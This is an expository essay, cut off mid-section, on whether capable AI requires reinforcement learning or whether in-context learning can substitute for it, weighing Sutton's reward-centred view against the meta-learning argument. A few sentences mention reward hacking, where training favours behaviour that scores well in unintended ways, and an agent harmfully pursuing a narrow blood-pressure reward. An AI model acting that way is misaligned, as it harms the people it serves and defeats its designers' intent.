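# Does capable AI need reinforcement learning, or can in-context learning take its place?

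## Reinforcement learning, in-context learning and what "required" can mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a machine by trial, error and reward. The system acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers later found that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can often do an unfamiliar task when given a few worked examples or just an instruction, without any change to their internal numbers. This ability is called in-context learning (ICL). During the 2010s many researchers regarded RL as the most likely route to general machine intelligence. ICL put that in doubt, because a model that learns new tasks from the text in front of it might need little or no reward-based training. The resulting dispute is partly about facts and partly about what people mean by "reinforcement learning"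 and "required".

### Learning from reward

Textbooks describe RL in terms of an agent and an environment. At each step t the environment is in some state s_t, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard. The agent takes an action a_t, and the environment returns a reward r_t, which is a single number, together with a new state. The record of one attempt from beginning to end is a trajectory. The agent's policy, π_θ(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and θ stands for the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, give the objective in its usual form:

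J(θ) = E[Σ γ^t r_t]

The sum is the return of one trajectory. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over all the trajectories the policy might produce.

Suppose a fruit-picking robot stands beside a small tree. If it picks there, it gets a reward of 5 and the attempt ends. If it walks on, it gets no reward for its first two moves and 10 for its third, at a larger tree. With γ = 0.9, picking at once has a return of 5 and walking on has a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If the policy walks on with probability p, the expected return is J = 5(1 − p) + 8.1p. This is 6.55 for an untrained robot that chooses at random (p = 0.5) and 7.79 for one that walks on nine times in ten. The training algorithm uses only the robot's attempts, not this formula, and changes θ so that actions from the better attempts become more likely. Policy-gradient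 methods, a common family of such algorithms, raise or lower the log-probability of each action in proportion to how far the return of its trajectory was above or below average.

Even this toy example shows two long-standing difficulties in RL. Walking on was the right decision but brought no immediate reward, so the algorithm has to work out which earlier action deserves credit for a later reward. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this the credit assignment problem. The robot must also explore sometimes, because it will never discover the larger tree if it never walks on. In supervised learning, the more common kind of training, someone supplies the right answer for every example and the algorithm adjusts the weights to reproduce it. RL doesn't need those answers, only a way to judge outputs. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic Large Language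 Models* that it is typically easier to judge whether an output is good than to write out a full set of good ones.

### Learning from the context

A language model begins with pretraining. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model estimates the probability of each possible next token given everything before it. Training then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The text supplies its own answers, so nobody has to label anything. Multiplying the successive estimates together gives the probability of a whole passage:

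P(w_1, …, w_k) = P(w_1) × P(w_2 | w_1) × … × P(w_k | w_1, …, w_{k−1})

This stage produces a base model, which continues text, often very well, but has had no further training to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers commonly add supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. They normally leave the weights fixed once training ends, so only the input varies from one request to the next. The context window limits how much of that input the model can take into account at once. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that this typically left room for 10 to 100 examples of a task. Current models accept far more tokens.

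Suppose a prompt contains an invented plural: "one tam, many tamoni; one birk, many birkoni; one sool, many sooloni; one fep, many". A capable model continues with "feponi", without any change to its weights. Its next-token probabilities depend on all the preceding text, and when three nouns have taken the ending -oni, a fourth probably will too. Without the three examples, the model would not have the rule. Brown and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-3. They gave it the definition of an invented verb, to "screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, and asked for a sentence using it. The model produced one about people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes", which uses an oddly spelled past tense of the new verb.

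Brown and colleagues described pretraining and in-context learning as two loops of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Pretraining is the slow outer loop, which changes the weights across an enormous range of texts, and in-context learning is the fast inner loop, which runs within a single input. They noted that a prompt might lead the model to learn a skill from scratch, or might only help it recognise a task it had met in pretraining, and they placed different tasks at different points between those extremes. Usage has varied since. *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark, reserves "in-context learning" for picking up a pattern from examples and uses "context learning" for acquiring new knowledge, such as the rules of a fictional legal system. In the debate about RL, "in-context learning" usually has a wider meaning that covers examples, instructions and feedback.

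An agent can learn the same skill through in-context learning or RL. *Context Language Models* (2026) is about agents that manage their own context, for instance by compressing earlier material when the window fills. Adding one sentence to the prompt changed when and how an agent did this. Separately, RL on the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, raised its score on a test of research questions by 13.7 percentage points, to 42.5%. The first result is about steering and the second is about accuracy, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. In practice, the instruction takes effect immediately and lasts as long as the prompt, while RL requires a training run and its effect stays in the weights.

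### From game-players to chatbots, and back to reward

RL earned its reputation in games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) list RL systems that equalled or exceeded human performance in backgammon, Atari video games, Go, chess, poker and StarCraft II. The best known is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo first learned by imitating human games, but its successor AlphaZero learned entirely by playing itself. In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao recalls that people often thought of RL as the "end game" of AI because it was hard to imagine a superhuman system without it. But these successes came in simulators with fixed rules and an unambiguous score. Silver and Sutton, who are among the strongest advocates of RL, concede that the agents of that period did not move on to open-ended problems in the real world.

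GPT-3 could attempt a wide variety of tasks from a prompt alone. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* explains that Silver and Sutton date an "era of human data" from its arrival. They say the field largely discarded learning from experience in favour of systems trained on what people had written. But GPT-3's developers, Brown and colleagues, expected that scaling up prediction would eventually "hit limits", and they named fine-tuning with reinforcement learning among the promising ways forward.

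RL returned, at first in a supporting role. Companies adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn base models into usable chatbots. In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward. The larger change came in 2024, when companies spent a growing share of their training budgets on the stages after pretraining, many of which use RL, according to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*. OpenAI's o1, released that September, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, were trained with RL to reason at length before answering. Much of this work is RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the outcome, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or whether code passes its tests. Van Duijn and colleagues call RL the basis of modern reasoning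 models, but they also report a growing role for learning from context while a model is in use.

### A problem, a training method and a behaviour

The older literature defines reinforcement learning as a problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes it as the problem facing an agent that must learn behaviour through trial and error in a changing environment. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) likewise says that RL is not a specific set of algorithms. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that even sorting pictures into categories fits this definition, if the agent has one action per category and is rewarded for the right choice. If RL means the problem of getting good results from an environment, then capable AI needs to deal with it, but we learn nothing from that about how to build the AI.

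In the industry, "doing RL" usually means the training method. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI business, says reinforcement learning happens when the weights change so that the model's most likely outputs earn more reward. A company can choose whether to do this and can calculate the cost.

A model with fixed weights may also try something, see the result in its context, and do better on the next attempt. This behaviour is usually called in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL). Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy as π_θ(a | s_t, C_t), where C_t is the context, for example the history of actions and rewards so far. The weights θ stay fixed while C_t grows, and performance improves as it grows. The name may be too strong, since Kwon and colleagues found that several language models improved almost as much when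 the rewards in their context were false.

In *When are LLM’s sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) used a language model to solve standard RL problems by trial and error without changing its weights. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a description of the states, actions and rewards in Python code, but withheld the rules for how actions changed the state. The model wrote ten candidate programs to serve as policies, the researchers ran them, and the model received the results of the best one and tried again. Across 19 environments, including mazes, robot arms and insulin dosing, this procedure matched or beat the best conventional RL algorithm in 15. It did worse at controlling the joints of simulated robots, where small continuous adjustments matter. However, Google had used RL to train Gemini, and the experiment cannot show how the model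 would have done without that training.

RL can also be used to improve in-context learning. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) used RL to make a model better at learning within its context, and the improvement carried over to environments that the model had never seen. Such a system relies on both RL and in-context learning, since reward was used to change its weights during training and it learns from its context during use.

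Silver and Sutton deliberately count as RL any algorithm that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, whether it adapts by updating weights or by responding to feedback in context. Under that definition, in-context learning from feedback could never replace RL because it would already be RL. The definition is consistent, but it prevents us from asking whether one can replace the other. It is clearer to use "reinforcement learning" for the training method and "in-context reinforcement learning" when the weights stay fixed.

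### Impossible, impractical or merely customary

"Required" can also mean different things. In its strongest sense, it means that no amount of data and computing power would produce capable AI without RL. Taken literally, this is hard to defend. Training produces a set of weights, and another procedure could in principle produce the same ones, for instance supervised fine-tuning on enough records of successful behaviour. A defender has to explain why those records would not exist unless some system had first acted and received a score. Silver and Sutton argue roughly this. They accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but write that it "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important subjects, since new theorems and technologies are not yet in any human data. Their claim therefore depends on how capable the AI has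 to be, and someone could reasonably hold that RL is required only for going beyond ordinary competence.

In a weaker sense, RL is required if doing without it is possible but too slow or too expensive. The evidence here compares the resources each method uses, so the result depends heavily on which resources are counted. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found their prompting method substantially more sample-efficient than RL in 14 of the 19 environments, meaning that it needed far fewer interactions with the environment. But the RL algorithms started from random weights, while Gemini had already been trained. The researchers acknowledge this asymmetry and defend the comparison on practical grounds, because someone with a task to solve can use a pretrained model. That is a fair defense for a practitioner, but the comparison is much weaker evidence about what it takes to produce the pretrained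 model.

People often call RL "required" when they mean only that the leading developers all use it now. They do, but this is weak evidence that RL is necessary, because researchers' preferences have already reversed twice. They moved away from RL after 2020 and back towards it from 2024, and in each period the prevailing method could look like the only option.

Separating these meanings narrows several familiar disagreements. One person says that agents now learn from feedback in their context, so RL is no longer needed. Another replies that learning from feedback is RL, so RL is still needed. They may agree on every fact about how the agents work. Or one person points out that every leading model has gone through RL, and another that base models can already solve many of the same problems. Both can be right, because the first is describing what developers do and the second what is possible.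 They could still disagree about whether a developer could build a highly capable system, at a reasonable cost, without reward ever having changed its weights. They could also disagree about whether RL in another model's past counts if the developer trains on answers copied from that model.

The answer affects how developers should spend a good deal of money and what safety problems they should look for. If RL is indispensable, they should invest in environments for models to act in, reliable ways of scoring the results, and computers that can generate enormous numbers of attempts, for which SemiAnalysis says the infrastructure requirements are "quite different". If prediction and context can produce most of the same abilities, developers should spend more of their budget on better text, more demonstrations and longer context windows. RL selects behaviour by its results, including behaviour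 that scored well in a way the designers did not intend, so a system that owes its abilities to RL will have been trained to pursue outcomes. A model that has only learned to predict text has not been trained that way. It may still imitate people who pursue goals, or take up a goal from its prompt, but developers would have different behaviour to look for.

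## The view that learning from reward is the foundation of intelligence

Richard Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found modern RL. He regards learning from reward as the basis of intelligence in animals and machines, and a system built on human text as a poor starting point. "Reward is enough" (2021), which he wrote with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, makes the general case for learning from reward. Sutton has since used that case to argue against language models.

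### One goal, many abilities

Sutton adopts the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He adds that any goal can take the form of a reward to maximise. A system with a general ability to maximise reward therefore has a general ability to achieve goals, which makes it intelligent "almost by definition", as Sutton told the psychologist Stephen Hanson in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021).

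The view's bolder claim is that a good enough learner, in a rich enough environment, could develop a wide range of abilities, including general intelligence itself, from a single reward. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) takes an example from the 2021 paper by Silver and his co-authors, in which a squirrel that hides nuts against future hunger needs motor control, perception, memory, knowledge and some social intelligence. The squirrel doesn't need a separate objective for each of these, because each helps it to eat. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) lists the abilities that Silver and his co-authors hoped to explain in this way: knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation, imitation and general intelligence.

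Sutton's favourite examples are AlphaZero and evolution. AlphaZero's only reward is the result of the game, yet it learns subtle concepts such as king safety. Evolution favours whatever reproduces, and has produced every kind of organism. These examples fit the hypothesis but don't test it against alternatives, and for that reason TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) accuses Silver and his co-authors of confirmation bias. It also objects that such arguments overlook assumptions built into the systems. For example, AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules of chess and a way to represent the board.

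Hanson asked why the paper said so little about how an agent builds a model of the world. Sutton answered that the paper was about the problem, not the methods for solving it. An agent needs a model to get reward, he said, so reward is enough to drive the creation of one. The paper's claim is therefore about RL as a problem, and it leaves open whether a system has to be trained with reward.

### Is it more than a redescription?

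Almost any behaviour can pass for reward-seeking. If someone sits still all day, we can always posit a reward for sitting still. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this move is empty. They examined Sutton's older claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. If the preferences obey four standard axioms of rational choice, each history h has a utility u(h). The reward for a new step t can then be the utility it adds:

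r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When the rewards are added up over a whole history, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the final history minus that of the starting point. So the claim is trivially true for every consistent goal. But the reward may depend on everything that has happened, and a real agent may be unable to compute it.

A more demanding version makes the reward depend only on the latest observation and action. Bowling and colleagues proved that this requires a fifth axiom, about how delay affects preferences, and that the utility must then satisfy

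u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is the step before the rest of the history, h, and the discount γ(t) may differ from step to step. Some everyday goals fail this test, such as a diner's goal of eating exactly one dessert. If going without has a reward of 0, one dessert is better than none only if its reward r is above 0. But two desserts are then worth r + γr, which is never less than r, so the formula can't represent a preference for one dessert over two. It can if the diner's observations include having already eaten one, because the two desserts then count as different steps and can have different rewards.

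The hypothesis therefore does make a substantive claim, about which goals a reward can express. Bowling and colleagues add in a footnote that RL may even be necessary, since any system able to achieve all our goals would have to maximise expected reward, "at least implicitly". A language model that had never received a reward in training would also meet that condition if it achieved the goals, so the footnote is also about RL as a problem to be solved, rather than as a training method.

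Vamplew and colleagues accept that intelligent agents maximise reward and dispute only that a single number is sufficient. Silver and his co-authors had said that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose an animal must choose between 10 units of food with no water, 10 of water with no food, and 4 of each. If food has weight w and water has weight 1 − w, one of the extremes always scores at least 5 while the compromise scores 4, so an animal that maximises the weighted sum starves or dies of thirst. A different formula, such as the smaller of the two amounts, would pick the compromise, so the example is an objection to weighted sums rather than to single numbers in general. Their point about changing priorities is harder to answer, because an agent that has seen only the combined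 score has little information about how to adapt when the balance between food and water shifts. They also think that a general AI built to maximise one number would be more likely to act unsafely.

Sutton replies that people trade off different kinds of things all the time, and keeps the single number as a "null hypothesis". Glukhov (2022) makes a broader objection in *Reward is not enough*. He argues that reward maximisation doesn't explain knowledge, language or imitation, and that the idea largely repeats radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by stimulus and reinforcement. Sutton argues that RL differs from behaviourism because behaviourists refused to talk about what goes on inside the mind, whereas RL researchers study it.

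### Experience in place of human data

By 2025 the hypothesis had become a research programme. In their "era of experience" essay, Silver and Sutton expected future agents to differ from chatbots in four ways (*[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025)). They would live in long streams of experience instead of short exchanges. They would act on and observe their environment directly as well as through dialogue. Their rewards would come from what happens in that environment rather than from human prejudgement. They would plan and reason about experience in ways that need not follow human thought.

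The proposal about rewards is the most consequential. In RLHF, a rater might approve health advice before anyone has followed it. A grounded reward might instead be the patient's blood pressure three months later, which can favour an idea that no rater would have endorsed. But someone must still choose the measurement, and an agent rewarded only for lowering blood pressure could recommend something harmful. Silver and Sutton suggest two levels, with a high-level objective that represents what people want and a lower-level reward function that selects and combines measurements to serve it. *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they never explain how this would work, or which signal should take priority when two conflict. Until someone does, the upper level will still depend on human judgement.

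RLVR already has part of what Silver and Sutton call for, since its rewards don't depend on a rater's opinion. But the attempts are usually separate episodes on problems that developers have chosen, so RLVR lacks most of what the two meant by a stream of experience.

### What Sutton thinks a language model lacks

In September 2025, in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton went beyond asking for more experience and called language models the wrong starting point. A chess move is right if it helps to win, but a model trained to predict text has no goal, he argued, so there is "no right thing to say". Patel suggested that imitation gives the model a prior, a reasonable first guess that RL can later improve. Sutton rejected this too, because a prior is an initial belief about what is true, and he sees nothing in a language model's training that could count as the truth.

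Pretraining does have a standard of correctness, which is the actual next token. But this standard measures how closely the model matches the text, so when the text contains an error, the model scores best by reproducing it. Sutton therefore has a point about pretraining alone. Patel's better reply was that developers then train models with RL to solve mathematics problems, and that these models surely have the goal of getting the answer right. By then, such models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton largely conceded the point for mathematics, agreeing that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he called mathematics a special case, because the consequences of a mathematical step can be computed, while those of an action in the physical world have to be learned.

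If RL can give a language model a goal in mathematics, the lack of a goal is no reason to reject language models as a foundation. It is still uncertain how far developers can extend such goals into areas where there is no easy and reliable way to check answers. The objection to priors is also weaker, because Sutton himself says that prior knowledge is legitimate once reward defines the right action and the agent can test what it was told. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. This is an argument against relying on imitation alone, since a proof checker outside the model can evaluate those outputs.

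Sutton's second complaint is that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. He told Patel that a model doesn't even predict how its user will reply. That is too strong, since a model pretrained on conversations has had to predict both sides of them, and text contains many records of what people did and what happened as a result. However, the model did not choose those actions, and records of other people's choices can mislead. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, for example, the records may make the drug look harmful. Someone who can give it to patients at random will find out whether it is. Learning by acting has an advantage over reading here, although a model can also learn the result of a randomised trial by reading about it.

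The third complaint is that surprise doesn't change a language model. Patel pointed out that models often notice halfway through a problem that their approach is wrong and start again. Both descriptions are accurate, because the surprise changes what the model does for the rest of that context but not its weights. Sutton wants a lasting change. He answered "Their weights never change" when an interviewer brought up in-context learning in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* in 2026.

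### How much of the learning comes from reward

A single number is a thin signal. Patel gave the example of someone who starts a company and may wait ten years for a payoff, while learning every day about clients and colleagues. Sutton's answer starts with the value function, V(s), a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given state. After each step the agent computes the temporal-difference error:

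δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

In chess there is no reward until the game ends. If a capture raises the estimated chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7, then with γ = 1 the error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the algorithm reinforces the capture at once. Similarly, each sign that the founder's company will succeed reinforces the steps that led to it.

Sutton's ideal agent also has a model of the world that predicts the results of its actions. He says the agent learns this model from everything it senses, of which reward is only "a small, crucial part". Most of what the agent knows would therefore come from prediction, as it does in a language model, so the two sides agree more than the slogan "reward is enough" suggests. They differ about what should be predicted, since Sutton's agent predicts the results of its own actions and a language model predicts text that people wrote.

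### The bitter lesson, read two ways

Sutton's confidence in learning from experience comes largely from the history of AI. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he argued that researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, did well for a while, and then lost to general methods, such as search and learning, that improve with more computation. Developers of language models often cite the essay in their own support. Sutton agrees in part, because language models do turn enormous amounts of computation into ability, but they depend on human text, and the internet has a finite supply. He expects systems that gather their own data to overtake language models, as AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo without using human games.

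Patel asked why a developer couldn't start with a language model and then add experience. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that researchers become attached to the approach they began with. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning should complement each other but have worked against each other.

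This argument generalises from a pattern, and its best example comes from a game with exact rules and a clear score. Robotics has neither, and there Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* draws the opposite conclusion from the same essay. Vedder thinks that large-scale pretraining by imitation, followed by RL in simulation, is winning in robotics just as it did with language. If so, the bitter lesson favours whichever method uses the most computation at the time, and imitation has used a great deal. Sutton has also put limits on the lesson, calling it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" when Patel asked whether it would still apply after human-level AI arrives.

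### A world too big to learn in advance

In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn throughout their lives. In his announcement, Sutton said that intelligence is "created and maintained from run-time experience" (quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). The company grew out of the OaK architecture, a design for an RL agent that Sutton presented in 2025. The agent plans with a learned model of the world, and all its components keep learning (Amii, *The OaK Architecture*, 2025).

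The founders' main argument is the big world hypothesis. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports it, Javed and Sutton's formulation is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. One reason is that the environment contains other agents, and two equally complex minds cannot fully model each other. Every agent must therefore rely on approximations. An approximation fitted to the part of the world the agent occupies will work better there than one that works well on average, so the agent has to keep refitting it as circumstances change. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes the hypothesis. Earlier work had imposed a limit on the agent's memory or computing power by hand. This paper instead treats the agent as a computation running inside its environment, which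 means the environment necessarily has the greater capacity.

Sonya Huang, who interviewed the pair for Sequoia Capital, asked whether synthetic data could fill the gap. Sutton called that "a big mistake", because any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. Javed gave the example of a drone that steers by echolocation, like a bat. Someone must already understand the task to generate useful training data for it, so progress depends on human experts. Huang replied that several self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation and done well. Javed didn't dispute this, but said engineers had to build those simulators, compare them with real roads and correct them repeatedly. Javed would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it. This argument rests on the human labour that simulators require, so it weakens to the extent that AI systems can do the engineering.

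*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with a rival, the "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that large models trained on different data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways, as if converging on reality. If that is right, an agent trained on a broad enough range of simulated tasks could cope with the real world immediately. The thesis grants that the big world hypothesis describes most real problems today, but leaves the longer-term question open.

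Even if the world is very big, it doesn't follow that learning must come from reward. A model could adapt to a new workplace by predicting the next line of its colleagues' documents, without any reward. Javed's position is milder than Sutton's remarks about dead ends. He told Sequoia Capital that he accepts any amount of pretraining, and training after it, but objects that the model then stops learning. He even counts the coding tool Cursor, whose makers update its autocomplete model from users' data, as an inefficient case of continual learning. Sutton called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and estimated that language makes up about a quarter of intelligence. The two still intend to train from scratch, because their algorithms have to learn how to learn while learning everything else. Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, so an early comparison with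 existing models would be a poor test.

### Reward from the first day of training

In *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-Based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that next-token prediction ties a model's reasoning to the particular facts it has read, so it fails on unfamiliar material. To separate reasoning from knowledge, they propose using RL from scratch to train a model to reason on a curriculum of artificial tasks, and keeping knowledge in a separate memory. The model would have a small context window, which leaves fewer accidental patterns to exploit. Developers could try this without waiting for a new kind of agent.

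In the paper, Improbable AI tested models on programming languages so obscure that little of their code appears in training data. One was Brainfuck, which has eight one-character instructions. They move along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, loop, and read or write a character. For example, the program `,[.,]` reads a character, prints it, and repeats until the input runs out. The other was Befunge, in which programs are laid out on a two-dimensional grid. The tasks called for elementary algorithms, and the prompts included the rules of the language and worked examples. The group reports that most models did poorly and that accuracy on sorting and copying in Brainfuck stayed near 0%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better.

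This was a fair test of in-context learning, because the prompt contained everything the models needed. It is much weaker support for using RL from the start. OpenAI built o1 by applying RL to a model that had first learned to predict text, so its better score favours the combination that Han and colleagues want to replace. They have more direct evidence from Go and from an artificial task about perpendicular vectors, where, according to Improbable AI, training by RL alone generalised better than imitation followed by RL. But both tasks have exact rules and automatic scoring, which natural language lacks. A randomly initialised language model rewarded only for sensible answers would also almost never produce one. Han and colleagues' artificial curriculum is meant to get round this, but it can work only if what the model learns from artificial tasks transfers to language.

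Coding agents have since found a way around the original difficulty. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested them on short introductory exercises in Brainfuck, Befunge-98 and two other obscure languages. The agents adapt through metaprogramming, which means writing a program that generates the required program. An agent can therefore reason in a language it knows well and use code to translate into the unfamiliar one. This looks less like a failure to separate reasoning from knowledge than the 2025 results did.

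Other researchers are trying to train models without human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a generator writes programs for a Brainfuck-like machine. The machine's eight basic instructions can in theory express any computation, but the researchers still used a little human knowledge. They added shortcuts for patterns that human programmers often use, such as clearing a cell, because these seemed to make self-play more efficient in preliminary experiments.

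### Squirrels, schools and seal hunting

Sutton's most distinctive evidence comes from animals. He told Patel that psychologists recognise basic animal learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but not for imitation. Infants, he argues, wave their hands and move their eyes without an example to copy. He considers school a recent exception, and notes that "squirrels don't go to school". In his view, understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

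Patel answered with anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on cultural evolution. Arctic seal hunters must know how to make the bait, find the animal and prepare the meat without poisoning themselves. No individual could work all this out by reasoning, so a culture discovers it over generations, and new hunters must start by copying their elders, perhaps with small adjustments. Sutton accepted the account but called it "a small thing on top of" trial-and-error and prediction learning.

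How small a part imitation plays in intelligence depends on what one is trying to build. Copying may be a small part of what a primate does and still account for most of the difference between a primate and an engineer. Patel made this point when he said that no other animal goes to the moon or makes semiconductors. Sutton's argument is strongest when it comes to discovery. Someone had to find each trick for catching seals before anyone could copy it, and trial and error is one of the main ways to make such discoveries.

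Sutton told Sequoia Capital that a child who hears the word "Paris" gets an example of the sound but not of the muscle movements that produce it. Javed added that copying another person's movements exactly would produce a different sound, because no two vocal tracts are the same. So even apparent imitation requires the child to experiment. This is a good explanation of why bodies need trial and error, but it doesn't apply to language models, because their examples are made of tokens, just as their outputs are. The examples show a model exactly which action to take. Infants never get such examples, which may be why imitation has taken language models so much further than it takes animals.

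### What evolution does to the comparison

Before a squirrel receives its first reward, evolution has already shaped its senses, its reflexes and what it finds rewarding. Vamplew and colleagues distinguish evolution from an animal's own learning. Evolution selects only for reproductive success, while an animal pursues food, water, company and relief from pain, usually with no idea of reproduction. Sutton told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary and that a squirrel's might have to do with nuts. In real squirrels, it is an intricate product of natural selection. An animal's reward for salt alone involves taste receptors, signals from the gut and detectors of the blood's concentration. A designer who wants to copy the squirrel must either write an equivalent reward function or run some process that finds one.

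If we count evolution as a slow form of RL, Sutton can cite it as a very large example of trial and error producing intelligence without imitation. But he can no longer cite the squirrel to show how much an individual can learn from reward with little prior knowledge. If we don't count it, because it changes genomes across generations and no individual learns from it, then much of the squirrel's ability came from something other than RL. Either way, comparing an animal's lifetime with the whole training of a language model is misleading, because pretraining has to supply some of what evolution gave the animal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also compared pretraining to evolution.

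Research on the brain suggests a similar division into slow and fast learning within a single life. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that RL trains the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and flexible behaviour. In their theory, the brain chemical dopamine carries a reward-based signal that gradually adjusts the region's connections over many tasks. Eventually the region can learn a new task through its activity alone, faster than its connections change. They demonstrated this with an artificial network trained by RL on simple gambling games. With its weights frozen, the network could still learn which option paid better in games it had not seen. It had acquired in-context reinforcement learning by being trained on reward. The theory is probably the best biological support for the idea that learning from reward comes first.

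Training without reward can also produce a network that learns quickly from examples in its context. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave networks 32 labelled examples of items belonging to two categories. People learn such categories better in blocks, one category at a time, when a simple rule separates them, and better in mixed order when no simple rule does. A network that could learn only by changing its weights always did better with mixed order, because in blocks, training on the second category overwrote what it had learned about the first. The researchers then trained networks on many rule-based tasks presented in blocks, using the error on labelled examples as the training signal. These networks could learn a new task from examples in their context without changing their weights, and like people, they did better with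 blocks when a simple rule separated the categories. This match with people is partly by design, because the researchers chose training tasks that would encourage it.

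## The view that in-context learning can do much of the work

Sutton objects that language models are trained without a goal, actions or consequences. Others argue that to predict a very large and varied body of text well, a network has to pick up grammar, facts, arithmetic and some reasoning, and it has to adjust quickly to each new document. They think this quick adjustment amounts to a general ability to learn, which a model can acquire without receiving a reward.

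### From prediction to learning to learn

The argument runs as follows.

1. Predicting varied text favours a model that works out what each document is doing. A page may contain a recipe, a column of sums, or a list of French words with their English translations. The next token is much easier to predict once the model has identified which.
2. A model that can do this for enough kinds of document has learned to learn. It cannot store an answer for every possible list and sum, so training pushes it towards general procedures for finding a rule in the text so far and applying it.
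3. Learning inside the context takes few examples. Pretraining has already done the slow part, so a handful of examples may settle which rule applies, where fine-tuning might need thousands.
4. Much of what researchers hoped to get from RL therefore comes from prediction alone. Silver and his co-authors wanted to explain knowledge, learning, language and generalisation as products of reward, and a model that predicts text well has at least some of each.

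Brown and colleagues proposed that pretraining is a form of meta-learning and ran the experiments that made the idea credible. The writer Gwern gave the fullest early version of the argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about the implications of GPT-3.

Gwern describes training as a series of increasingly hard lessons, and measures progress in bits of error per character. A model that guesses blindly among 256 possible characters needs 8 bits for each one. Learning how often each letter and space occurs brings this down to about 5. Learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. People get closer to 0.7 on the same task. A good model at that stage falls short of a person on a large number of rare and difficult cases, such as whether a character who died ten sentences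 ago can speak, or whether ice cream melts in a freezer. Each of these barely affects the average. Always choosing the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", saves less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice a wrong one. Gwern concludes that the last small reductions in error require most of what we think of as intelligence.

A model could also reduce its error by memorising, and early in training it often does. In Gwern's example, a network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a method for adding would take up, so memorising is more efficient at first. But the internet contains far too many sums to store, and the simplest way to predict them all is to add. Gwern argues that the same applies to learning itself, because when documents contain a great many slightly different tasks, a general method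 for learning tasks takes up less space than learning each one separately.

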